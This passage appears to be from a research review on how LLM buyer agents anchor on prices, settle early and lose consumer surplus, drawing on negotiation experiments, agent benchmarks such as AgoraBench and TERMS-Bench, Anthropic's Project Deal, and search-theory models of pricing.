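A seller's price can reveal something about costs or about what others charge. Orr and Guthrie point out that house buyers are usually reasonable to rely on the list price. Buyers err when they give it too much weight, and a rise in the final price doesn't show on its own whether they did.

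In three bargaining experiments reported in Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001), whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator concentrated on something that contradicted the offer, such as the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's limit or his or her own target. The groups were small, with Orr and Guthrie listing 16 to 20 for each, and the correlations they list between the first offer and the outcome are 0.30 to 0.40.

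Orr and Guthrie combined 19 results from 16 articles on simulated negotiations and found an average correlation of 0.497 between the first number and the outcome. The correlation was 0.54 when the first number was the only price the recipient had, and 0.38 when the recipient also knew something about the other side's position, such as its costs. Experienced negotiators seemed less affected by the first number, but few of the studies included any.

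They interpret the average as a rise of about 50 cents in the final price for every extra dollar on the opening offer. That doesn't follow, because the average is a correlation, which measures how closely two numbers move together. It equals the rise per dollar only if opening and final prices are equally spread out. In one of the experiments they describe, buyers of a used truck heard that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 elsewhere. The buyers paid $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 respectively, a rise of about 32 cents per dollar.

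The largest review is newer. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They separated three results that are easy to run together:

- Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who didn't, by 0.42 standard deviations.
- The size of the first offer and the final agreement had a correlation of 0.62.
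- When researchers assigned the first offer, ambitious offers beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations.

Only the last of these comes from experiments that set the size of the offer, so it is the best evidence that a higher opening causes a higher price. A correlation between the two can also arise because sellers with better goods both open and settle higher.

Petrowsky and colleagues also used seven methods to check whether journals had favoured positive results. Three methods reduced the advantage of going first to between −0.13 and 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. For assigned offers, two methods reduced the effect to 0.32 and 0.56, and the 0.56 estimate was no longer clearly different from zero. Three others found nothing to correct. The corrections affected the correlation less. Who makes the first offer therefore probably matters less than how ambitious that offer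 is.

They then ran their own experiment, in which 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers from the first round to the last, but they also made buyers angrier and more likely to expect the talks to fail.

### A camera at $550 or $520

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) reports a similar test on LLMs using AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets where one LLM agent bargains with another. The seller's first price is always more than the buyer is willing to pay, so a buyer that respects its limit has to bargain or walk away. This makes AgoraBench better for testing anchoring than Magentic Marketplace, where agents could simply pay the first price.

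In the simplest market, the item was a camera. The seller opened at $550 or $520, or the buyer named the first price. The last column is calculated from the first two prices.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Rise per extra dollar asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 42 cents |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 49 cents |
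| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 18 cents |

All three models paid more when the seller asked for more. Oh and colleagues also conclude that buyers gain by making the first offer, but only the two Pro models did. Flash paid its highest average price when it went first, perhaps because it opened too high, which Petrowsky and colleagues call mis-anchoring in people.

Some of the differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. The averages also leave out failed negotiations. In AgoraBench's main results for the same kind of market, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal in 72% of its negotiations and Flash in 62%. If a higher opening price caused more negotiations to fail, the averages for the $550 and $520 opening prices would cover different sets of negotiations.

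Splitting the difference could also explain a figure close to 50 cents, and more simply than distorted judgement would. Suppose a buyer always counters at $400, whatever the seller asks, and the two then meet halfway. They settle at $475 if the seller opened at $550, and at $460 if it opened at $520. The final price rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar in the opening price, although the buyer's view of the camera's value stays the same. Petrowsky and colleagues recorded the first counteroffer because it would show whether the opening price had influenced the amount the buyer chose to offer. The principal pays more in either case, but an agent that splits differences too readily needs a different remedy from one that misjudges value.

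Some LLM buyers don't stay near their own earlier offers, let alone the seller's. In one AgoraBench transcript, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 and agreed. Human buyers generally raise their offers during a negotiation.

### Bargaining over quantity

Business buyers may bargain over quantity as well as price, which makes anchoring harder to detect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was.

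In such a market, a buyer's opening quantity could closely predict the final quantity without any anchoring, because demand affects both. A buyer that expects to sell a lot asks for a lot and ends up with a lot. Suppose three low-demand buyers open at 40, 50 and 60 units and settle at 50, 44 and 50 respectively, while three high-demand buyers open and settle 100 units higher. The correlation between opening and final quantities is zero within each group, but about 0.99 across all six buyers.

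Comparing only buyers with the same demand would remove that problem but leave others. If the seller accepts the first proposal, the opening and final quantities are identical, so every immediate acceptance strengthens the correlation even though there was no bargaining for the opening to influence. Differences between models could also strengthen it, if some tend to ask for and accept larger quantities than others. But openings probably vary less among buyers with the same demand than across all buyers, which tends to lower the correlation. A better test would assign the opening quantity at random and count immediate acceptances separately.

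In Liang and Xu's negotiations, proposing first seems to have made little difference to how the gains were divided. The researchers told the agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation that their design could explain. The model's capability, the type of buyer and who proposed first together accounted for the other 10%.

These agents also didn't settle quickly. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and created more value, partly because the weakest often accepted contracts that lost one side money. The tendency to pay at once in Magentic Marketplace therefore doesn't extend to every kind of deal. Liang and Xu's agents had a single counterpart and a detailed description of the payoffs, so they had reason to calculate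 and no other seller to wait for.

### A budget as the reference point

The number that most affects a buyer agent's deal may come from its principal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2025 or earlier negotiate over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost. The buyer always made the first offer and had instructions to get the lowest possible price within its budget.

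The researchers gave buyers five different budgets for the same products. For a laptop that retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $700, these would be:

| Budget level | Rule | Laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% above retail | $1,200 |
| Retail | Retail price | $1,000 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $850 |
| Wholesale | Wholesale cost | $700 |
| Low | 20% below wholesale | $560 |

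Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept once the price fell below their budget, though their instructions were to get the lowest price they could. Zhu and colleagues call this early settlement. Buyers with lower budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products.

In these cases the agent seems to judge an offer against its budget rather than the seller's opening price. The principal meant the budget as a ceiling, but the agent treats it like the aspiration level in Simon's theory of satisficing, the point at which an option is good enough to accept. If the laptop's seller comes down to $980, a buyer with $1,200 to spend is $220 under budget and may see no reason to keep negotiating, while a buyer with $850 has to continue.

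Part of the difference follows from the budgets. A buyer that obeys an $850 limit can't buy at a discount of less than 15%, so its completed deals will show larger discounts even if it bargains no harder. Its failed negotiations have no final price to count. The fairest comparison is between the two highest budgets, because both let the buyer pay the full retail price. If buyers with $1,200 paid more than buyers with $1,000, the limit alone couldn't explain the difference.

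The experiment also can't show how the seller's first price affects a buyer, because the buyer spoke first and both sides saw the retail price before either made an offer. The retail price could have been an anchor, and it was the same at every budget level.

### Bargaining in 2026

Newer models nearly always reach a deal, but the terms differ widely. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM agents, mostly based on 2026 models, in a simulation called TERMS-Bench. Each agent played 1,800 price negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller. Its counterpart was a program with fixed rules and a hidden limit, and an LLM only put the program's decisions into words. Every agent faced the same set of situations, so tougher opponents can't explain an agent's worse results.

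The table covers negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides. The last column gives the agent's average share of the possible gain, which is the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Agent | Deals reached | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
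| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Simple rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 39% |

When the two sides' limits are $100 apart, Opus 4.6 keeps $69 on average and Doubao $52, although Doubao reaches a deal slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues sort the agents into five styles: opening ambitiously and holding firm, opening ambitiously and then giving way, taking a middle course, accepting readily, and refusing. GLM-5.1 opened ambitiously, while Doubao compromised quickly. No agent changed its style when its counterpart behaved differently, so how soon an agent settles looks like a fairly stable feature of the model.

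"Anchor" in these labels refers to the agent's own opening price. The simulation also drew the counterpart's opening price at random, which is what a test of anchoring needs, but the results would take some care to interpret. At each turn, the simulated seller gives up a fraction of the distance between its last price and its limit. If that fraction is λ and we ignore random variation, its price after n concessions is

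limit + (1 − λ)ⁿ × (opening price − limit)

With λ at 0.2, about 33% of the distance between the seller's opening price and its limit remains after five concessions. A seller with a $100 limit would then be asking $116.38 if it opened at $150, or $122.94 if it opened at $170. A buyer that always accepts at that point pays $6.56 more when the seller opens $20 higher, or 33 cents per extra dollar. This is almost exactly the effect seen in the human truck buyers, even though this buyer ignores the opening price.

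An outside reference price can also help an agent. In a second version of TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues used price histories for 831 Amazon products and showed the agents each product's usual price range. The stronger models tended to gain a larger share than before, while the weaker ones tended to get a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strong models used the reference price well. This resembles Orr and Guthrie's finding that a first number has less influence on people who have other information.

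Information about the other side's limit had the opposite effect in another study of recent models. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over cheap groceries. In each round, both agents named a price simultaneously. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Each agent knew its own limit and either the other's exact limit or only a range for it.

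Every model did worse as a buyer when it knew the seller's limit. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 70% of the gain as a buyer if it knew only the range of the seller's limit, and 52% if it knew the exact figure. When the seller knew only a range for the buyer's limit, knowing the seller's exact limit reduced Claude's share from 53% to 32%. GPT-5.5's share fell by about ten percentage points in each case.

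Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this partly by anchoring on the agent's own expectations. Suppose a seller of rice won't go below $1.90, but the buyer knows only that the limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer tends to open near $1.20, and although it concedes a lot afterwards, it still finishes ahead. A buyer that knows the limit is $1.90 rarely bids below it. Agents that knew only the range opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides had full information.

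In Galinsky and Mussweiler's second experiment, people responding to a first offer lost their disadvantage when they thought about the opponent's limit. The comparison with the LLM agents is loose, because the agents chose their first prices without seeing the other side's. The LLM result may also depend on the model, since the smaller Qwen3-8B didn't show it. Still, a principal who learns a seller's lowest price shouldn't assume that telling the agent will get a better deal.

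## How much consumer surplus does early stopping cost?

No published study has measured how much buyers lose when an agent stops searching too soon, but the scoring in Magentic Marketplace gives a rough idea of the amounts. Paying for the first suitable offer usually costs the customer a few dollars. If the agent buys something unsuitable, the customer loses the full price and doesn't get the meal they wanted. The loss also depends on the baseline, since an agent can fall well short of the best possible purchase and still do better than the customer would have alone.

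### The surplus formula and four baselines

Bansal and colleagues score each purchase with one formula:

surplus = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. The researchers chose the factor of two so that a suitable purchase at the average price gives the customer a surplus equal to the restaurant's revenue. If the agent buys nothing, the customer's surplus is zero.

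The study compared the agents with four simple buyers that differ in what they know. Suppose an order costs $20 on average, so it is worth $40 to the customer. Four restaurants serve the food. One charges $14 but has no live music, which the customer requires. The other three meet every requirement and charge $16, $20 and $24.

| Baseline | What it knows | What it buys | Customer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
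| Random, items only | Menus | Any of the four | $11.50 on average |
| Cheapest | Menus and prices | The $14 meal without music | −$14 |
| Random, full fit | Menus and amenities | Any of the three suitable meals | $20 on average |
| Optimal | Menus, amenities and prices | The $16 meal | $24 |

The cheapest-price buyer does so badly here because the cheapest restaurant lacks the music. It would do better in a market where cheap restaurants had music as often as expensive ones.

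When the agents wrote their own search queries, proprietary models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the cheapest-price buyer and the buyer that knew only menus, but not the one that picked at random among fully suitable businesses. When the agents received the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the random buyer and came very close to the optimum.

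The small open-weight models lost more under ordinary search. Qwen3-4B did nearly as well as GPT-4o at hiring contractors when it was given the three best matches, but it struggled when it had to find matches itself. GPT-OSS-20B was a partial exception, because it beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market with either kind of search.

The random buyer with full fit is the most useful of the four for judging early stopping. If fast sellers charge the same as slow ones, an agent that always takes the first suitable offer should do about as well as this buyer. An agent that scores lower must be losing the difference by buying unsuitable things, failing to buy, or paying more than average, rather than by taking the first suitable offer.

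### A $20 order worth $40

In the example, the customer gets $24 of surplus if the agent finds the $16 restaurant. If the agent pays $20 for a suitable meal instead, the surplus falls by 17%, to $20. If it pays $20 for an unsuitable meal, the customer loses $20.

If an agent pays $20 every time and misses a requirement in one purchase out of four, the buyer gains $20 of surplus on each of three purchases and loses $20 on the fourth. The average surplus is $10 per purchase, 58% below the $24 optimum. Overpaying accounts for $4 of the $14 lost per purchase, and missed requirements account for the other $10.

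More generally, if the agent gets a suitable meal with probability q and always pays P dollars, its average surplus is 40q − P dollars. Each percentage point increase in q is therefore worth 40 cents per purchase. Missing a requirement in one purchase out of ten reduces surplus as much as overpaying by $4 on each of the ten.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the meal is worth twice its average price. The next table repeats the calculation for three assumed values of the meal.

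| Value of the meal | Best possible surplus | Suitable meal at $20 | Always $20, one in four unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $14 | $10 (29% loss) | $2.50 (82% loss) |
| $40 | $24 | $20 (17% loss) | $10 (58% loss) |
| $60 | $44 | $40 (9% loss) | $25 (43% loss) |

Overpaying costs $4 in every row, which is between 9% and 29% of the best possible surplus. As the value rises, missed requirements cost more in dollars but a smaller percentage, because the best possible surplus rises faster. Dollar losses are easier to apply to another market than percentages, which depend on the choice of multiplier.

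The formula also counts an unsuitable purchase as worth nothing, which usually overstates the loss. Someone who wanted live music and got a good dinner without it has not usually lost the full $40. If the unsuitable meal were worth half as much as a suitable one, the agent that misses a requirement once in four purchases would average $15 instead of $10, a loss of 38%. Missed requirements would still cost slightly more than overpaying. If the shop accepts returns, the only loss might be the trouble of sending the purchase back.

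A different scoring rule can make the same purchase look much worse. Li and colleagues score each purchase in their mock stores from 0 to 1, with zero for any purchase that breaks a requirement. Otherwise, they square the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved on each preference, then average the squares. If the customer had a $24 limit and wanted the lowest price, paying $20 when $16 was available would achieve half the possible improvement, for a score of 0.25. Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the same purchase keeps 83% of the surplus.

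With all the steering devices on, purchases that missed the best product in Li and colleagues' standard stores scored about 0.11 on average. This poor score doesn't mean the shoppers lost 89% of their surplus.

### Why nobody has isolated the loss

Bansal and colleagues' arrival-order test is the one that shows agents taking the first offer, but it reports only how often they chose each offer. Calculating a loss would also require the price and fit of the offers they passed up. The paper's welfare tests measure surplus, but an agent can lose surplus there by writing to the wrong businesses, misreading a reply, failing to pay or bargaining badly. The declines of 4.3% to 65.4% on longer lists don't isolate early stopping either, because they compare each agent with itself on a shorter list.

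The welfare totals set an upper limit on the cost of early stopping. In the larger restaurant market, the best possible total was about $2,200 for 100 customers, or $22 each. With a hundred search results, GPT-4.1 reached about $1,700 and Sonnet 4 about $600, so their customers were on average $5 and $16 short of the optimum. Early stopping may have cost far less than that, and it can't have cost more unless the agents could have bargained below the listed prices.

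In Li and colleagues' largest store, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on the first page in every steered run and never bought the best product. Early stopping may explain this, but the steered store also used badges, discounts and delayed prices, any of which could also have led to worse choices. The researchers later gave agents a tool that led them both to search more widely and to check unresolved facts, so the resulting improvement doesn't isolate the effect of wider search.

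A simulation of a related bias shows how researchers could separate such effects. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) tests every combination of four influences on AI shoppers: list position, badges, manipulation by sellers, and decoy products. List position alone harmed consumers by 29.4%, and all four together by 37.1%. Manipulation alone left consumers 10.3% better off. The cost of one bias can therefore depend on which others are present, and early stopping is unlikely to have the same cost for every agent.

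### A test that would isolate it

Researchers could pause a run when the agent is about to pay, copy it, and let the copies continue differently. Suppose Alice's agent holds a suitable offer of $20 for a meal worth $40 to her. Two more offers are coming, one for a suitable meal at $17 and one for an unsuitable meal at $15. A restaurant that the agent never contacted would have sold her a suitable meal for $16. If the agent sees all three offers, it buys the $15 meal 10% of the time, mistakenly judging it suitable, and otherwise buys the $17 meal.

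| Copy of the run | What it buys | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays at once | The $20 meal | $20 |
| The agent waits for both offers, then chooses | The $17 meal, or the $15 one by mistake | $19.20 |
| A program with full information picks from the same three offers | The $17 meal | $23 |
| A program with full information picks from the whole market | The $16 meal | $24 |

The agent that pays at once falls $4 short of the optimum, but waiting would have made Alice 80 cents worse off, because this agent is too likely to pick the wrong meal when it has a choice. Waiting would help only if the agent made that mistake less than about 8% of the time. An agent that never made it would gain $3 by waiting.

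The difference between the first two rows is the loss from paying early, and the difference between the second and third is the loss from choosing badly. The last dollar of the loss comes from not contacting the cheapest suitable restaurant. To find out whether the agent contacted too few restaurants or just the wrong ones, the researchers could let another copy of the agent write to five more restaurants of its choice.

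A test of how much consumer surplus is lost to early stopping would need many customers, because a single purchase would provide little evidence. It would also need offers that differ in price and fit and arrive in random order, and it would have to subtract the cost of waiting from the gains of longer search.

Another approach is to put a price on the habit of stopping early. *A Cue's Hidden Price* does this for marketing cues and finds that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would pay 19.8% more for headphones with a cue suggesting authority, but only 1.6% more for a pair with a scarcity cue. A similar test could measure the strength of the habit by finding how much cheaper a second offer must be before an agent will wait for it. The cost to the principal would also depend on how often a cheaper offer was coming.

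### An optimum that ignores search costs

Bansal and colleagues' optimal buyer knows every price and amenity without asking. Its result is a useful upper bound, but no real buyer could reliably match it. A fairer standard is the best result available to a buyer who starts with the same information as the agent and pays for each enquiry.

Search theory gives exact figures for such a buyer in the earlier market, where every seller's item is suitable and all prices from $10 to $20 are equally likely. The average price is $15, so the item is worth $30 under Bansal and colleagues' rule. The table compares the consumer surplus of a buyer who uses the right reservation price with that of a buyer who always takes the first offer, after subtracting the cost of every quote, including the first.

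| Cost of one quote | Surplus with the best stopping rule | Surplus from always taking the first offer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $19 | $14.95 | 21% |
| $0.80 | $16 | $14.20 | 11% |
| $5 | $10 | $10 | None |

A program can likely get quotes at little cost, so the first row is probably the most relevant to buyer agents. In the last row, taking the first offer is the best policy. But in a market with 99 sellers, a buyer with no search costs would check every seller and expect to pay $10.10, for a surplus of $19.90. Measured against that benchmark, the buyer in the last row loses half the surplus, although no stopping rule could have done better.

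*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) measures consumer surplus after subtracting a charge for every token an LLM buyer reads or writes. The charge is assumed, not estimated from real computing prices. The buyer chooses between two subscription offers or declines both. It sees both offers from the start, so the experiment doesn't test when an agent stops searching, but researchers could score search the same way by adding a charge for each message and each minute of waiting.

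Ning's results also show that the share of correct choices is an unreliable measure of consumer surplus. Agents with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for agents that received verified total prices. The calculator agents also left consumers with more surplus when every combination of sellers' prices and fee descriptions was equally common, but that advantage could reverse when sellers set their prices strategically.

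### What would the principal have done alone?

Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to compare it with doing the search themselves. Suppose Alice would otherwise spend 20 minutes phoning two restaurants and pay $18 for a suitable meal worth $40 to her. If her time is worth $15 an hour, the calls cost her $5, leaving a surplus of $17. An agent that always pays $20 for a suitable meal gives her a surplus of $20, less a few cents of computing. Alice is about $3 better off with the agent, even though it misses the $16 restaurant.

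That advantage disappears if even a small share of the agent's choices are unsuitable. If each unsuitable meal loses her $40 of value, she would be better off phoning when the agent chooses one more than 7.5% of the time. If her time were worth $30 an hour, that limit would rise to 20%. Time she spends checking the agent's work would lower both limits.

People may not search very thoroughly either. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five LLMs with field data on human shoppers and found that the agents searched more extensively. Agents and people were both less likely to inspect lower-ranked products, but rank affected the agents less. An agent can therefore stop too soon by the standard of search theory and still inspect more products than its principal would have.

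More searching does not necessarily lead to a better purchase, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Magentic Marketplace showed. A direct comparison of people and agents would give both the same shopping tasks and score them on price, fit and time. The closest experiment uses a bargaining game instead of shopping tasks.

In that experiment, from *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Human groups in an earlier study of the same game achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. In simulations, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents achieved 59.5%, which is about 11% more than the human groups but still 40% short of the maximum. That maximum assumes knowledge of everyone's private values, which no player had.

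The researchers then let 243 people use the same model as an adviser, as a coach that commented on their plans, or as a delegate that acted for them. Groups with access to the delegate scored 8.4 percentage points higher than the human groups. That difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10), so the benefit of delegating is uncertain even here.

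For another game, 44% of the participants said they would prefer the adviser and 19% the delegate. Some said they liked to stay in control. Control may matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to let an agent spend their money, but a surplus formula based on value, price and time doesn't include it.

In Lucier and colleagues' model, information about what each buyer inspects and how the purchase turns out reaches the market and affects later buyers' searches. Making the same inspections cheaper raises consumer surplus in the long run, but more informative searches can lower it if only aggregate results reach the market. An agent's early stopping could therefore, in principle, harm or help later buyers.

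### Would the principal notice a worse deal?

Even a principal with a clear baseline may find it hard to tell a good purchase from a poor one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market for real belongings among 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

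Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods after only one run, an all-Opus run with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less on average than one represented by Haiku, and a seller represented by Opus received $2.68 more. The buyer's saving was about 12% of the average price of $20.05. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

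These differences compare prices for the same belonging, which only one person was selling. They therefore mostly reflect how well the agents bargained rather than how many sellers they tried, and don't measure early stopping. Anthropic also notes that the completed deals were not a random sample, so the estimates could be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

The participants' opinions of their deals differed much less than the prices did. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were 0.2 points out of 7 more satisfied with their deals when they had Opus, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

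Participants also ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which was real. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because with 28 people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be from about 40% to 80%. Someone could also reasonably prefer the Haiku run because it got them an item they liked more, even at a higher price.

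Still, these participants had more information than most principals would, since they could compare four sets of purchases. Someone whose agent buys from the first seller that responds would normally see only the receipt, with no record of later offers.

Mistakes about fit can be easier to spot. One participant came to collect a snowboard and found it was the exact model he already owned. His agent had judged his taste correctly, but the interview, which lasted less than ten minutes, evidently hadn't revealed that he had no need for a second one.

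## How would sellers respond to buyers that stop early?

If buyer agents pay whoever answers first, a seller gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its price or improving its food. Bansal and colleagues expect this to start an arms race in response speed, because a better offer earns nothing if it arrives too late. They inferred this from how often the agents accepted the first offer. They did not observe it, because their market was static and sellers could not learn that faster answers won more sales.

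Most of the money sellers spend on a race to reply first would be wasted. Suppose three sellers reply after three, five and eight seconds, and the order would bring any of them a $10 profit. The second seller can win the order and its $10 profit by cutting its reply time to two seconds, but the customer gets an answer only one second sooner.

Sellers could also raise prices, since they have little reason to keep them low for an agent that never looks at a second offer. Economists have studied this problem since 1971 and have shown that even fairly careful buyers can pay far too much.

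### How a 5-cent search cost can double the price

*A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) is about buyers who reject any price that seems too high but must make some effort to try another seller. Suppose an item costs every seller $10 to supply, is worth $20 to every buyer, and currently sells for $12 everywhere. A buyer gets the first quote free and pays 5 cents for each one after that.

1. A buyer with one quote expects every other seller to charge $12, so buying elsewhere would cost $12.05 in all.
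2. The buyer's reservation price is therefore $12.05, and the seller can charge that much without losing the sale.
3. Every other seller can do the same, so the usual price becomes $12.05.
4. Buyers learn to expect $12.05, which raises their reservation price to $12.10.

The price keeps rising until it reaches $20, the monopoly price. No seller gains by cutting its price, because buyers learn a price only by asking, so a cheaper seller attracts no extra visitors. Anderson and Renault (2016), in *Firm pricing with consumer search*, point out that this result is extreme. If quotes were free, competition between just two sellers would push the price down to $10.

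Agents that accept any offer worth having would make this easier still, because sellers could charge them $20 immediately.

Once every seller charges $20, an experiment would measure no loss from early stopping, even though buyers pay $10 more than they would if quotes were free.

Diamond noted that the result depends on strong assumptions. He expected prices to settle below the monopoly level, though probably still above cost, if a reputation for low prices brought a seller more visitors. He also suspected that "tourists", whose willingness to pay doesn't depend on local prices, might lower the price for everyone else.

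An agent with a firm spending limit would resemble one of these tourists. Suppose every seller has a cost of $10 per item and charges $20, but some agents refuse to pay more than $14. A seller that drops its price to $14 earns $4 from every buyer who asks, instead of $10 from only those without the limit. The cut raises the seller's profit if more than 60% of buyers have the limit.

Differences between products can also weaken Diamond's result. Anderson and Renault explain that buyers then keep looking for a product that suits them better, which forces sellers to compete. But this helps less when a product either fits or doesn't, as with Alice's restaurants. Once she has found one that fits, no other would suit her better. If half of restaurants fit, finding another that does takes two enquiries on average, which cost 10 cents. The restaurant she has found can therefore add 10 cents to the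 expected price instead of 5.

Sellers may also control how much buyers learn about their products. Whitmeyer (2020), in *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox*, finds that this control restores monopoly profits even when products differ. If sellers advertise their prices, however, they price at cost, although buyers still do not actively search. Visible prices could therefore protect agents that search very little, as long as the agents use those prices to decide which sellers to contact.

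### How buyers who compare protect those who don't

Prices can also fall if some buyers see every price. In *A Model of Sales*, Varian (1980) studied a market where informed buyers go to the cheapest store and the rest pick one at random.

Suppose two sellers each have a cost of $10, buyers value the item at $20, and only some buyers compare both sellers. If both sellers charged $15, either could cut its price to $14.99 and win every buyer who compares. If both charged $10, either could do better by charging $20 and selling only to buyers who don't compare. No single price is stable, so both sellers keep changing their prices unpredictably, much as shops do when they hold sales.

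The average price is easier to work out than the individual prices. Each seller can always charge $20 and sell only to its half of the non-comparing buyers. Competition for the other buyers removes any profit beyond that. Together, the sellers therefore earn 10(1 − s) dollars per buyer, which makes the average price paid

10 + 10(1 − s).

The last two columns of the table come from a formula in Anderson and Renault for how often sellers charge each price. According to *It takes two to tango*, the two-seller market has only one equilibrium, so no other stable pattern of prices would give different figures.

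| Buyers who compare | Average price paid | Paid by those who don't compare | Paid by those who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $20 | – |
| 10% | $19 | $19.03 | $18.73 |
| 50% | $15 | $15.49 | $14.51 |
| 90% | $11 | $11.64 | $10.93 |

When nine in ten buyers compare offers, even an agent that takes the first offer pays only $11.64, mostly because competition for the buyers who compare keeps prices low.

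This gives each principal only a weak incentive to get a better agent. When half of buyers compare offers, switching to an agent that compares saves its owner 98 cents per purchase, and the saving never exceeds about $1.04, whatever share of buyers compares. Yet if that share rises from 50% to 90%, buyers who compare and buyers who don't both pay between $3.50 and $4 less.

Buyers won't all compare quotes if a second quote costs anything. Anderson and Renault note that if they all did, sellers would charge only their costs, and nobody would have a reason to pay for a second quote. But if a second quote costs 5 cents and buyers decide in advance whether to get one, comparing remains worthwhile until about 99.8% of buyers do it, when the average price is about $10.02. The same market could also stay at $20 with nobody comparing, because a second quote saves nothing when all prices are equal.

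Adding sellers can raise the price paid by agents that don't compare offers. Suppose a third seller joins, half of buyers compare all three, and all three sellers follow the same pricing strategy. The average price paid stays at $15, but buyers who don't compare now pay an average of $16.05, while those who do pay $13.95. With more rivals, each seller is less likely to be the cheapest, so it has more reason to charge a high price to buyers who don't compare.

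Varian's uninformed buyers choose a store at random, while first-offer agents choose the fastest seller. If one of the two sellers is always faster, it gets all the buyers who don't compare. It can earn 10(1 − s) per buyer in the market by charging the non-comparing buyers $20, so it will never charge less than 10 + 10(1 − s). The slower seller can match that lowest price and win the comparing buyers, which earns it 10s(1 − s).

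When half of buyers compare, the faster seller earns $5 per buyer and the slower one $2.50, and the average price rises from $15 to $17.50. Being faster is therefore worth $2.50 per buyer. It would be worth $10 if nobody compared, but only 10 cents if nine in ten buyers did. Buyers who compare thus lower prices and give sellers less reason to compete on speed.

### What happens when search improves?

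Lucier and colleagues (November 2026 version) study how better search changes a market over time. Their buyers see prices in advance and search optimally, so the results apply to agents that make good use of easier search. An agent that always takes the first offer would not benefit in the same way.

In Lucier and colleagues' model, buyers learn from earlier inspections, so a good caterer that fails its first few through bad luck may never be inspected again. Buyers are more willing to try it when inspections are cheaper. At fixed prices, cheaper search therefore never reduces the number of sellers that buyers collectively learn about, which helps explain why consumers gain in the long run. Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper search also never reduces surplus when sellers set their own prices, provided that all the sellers that buyers have learned about are equally good.

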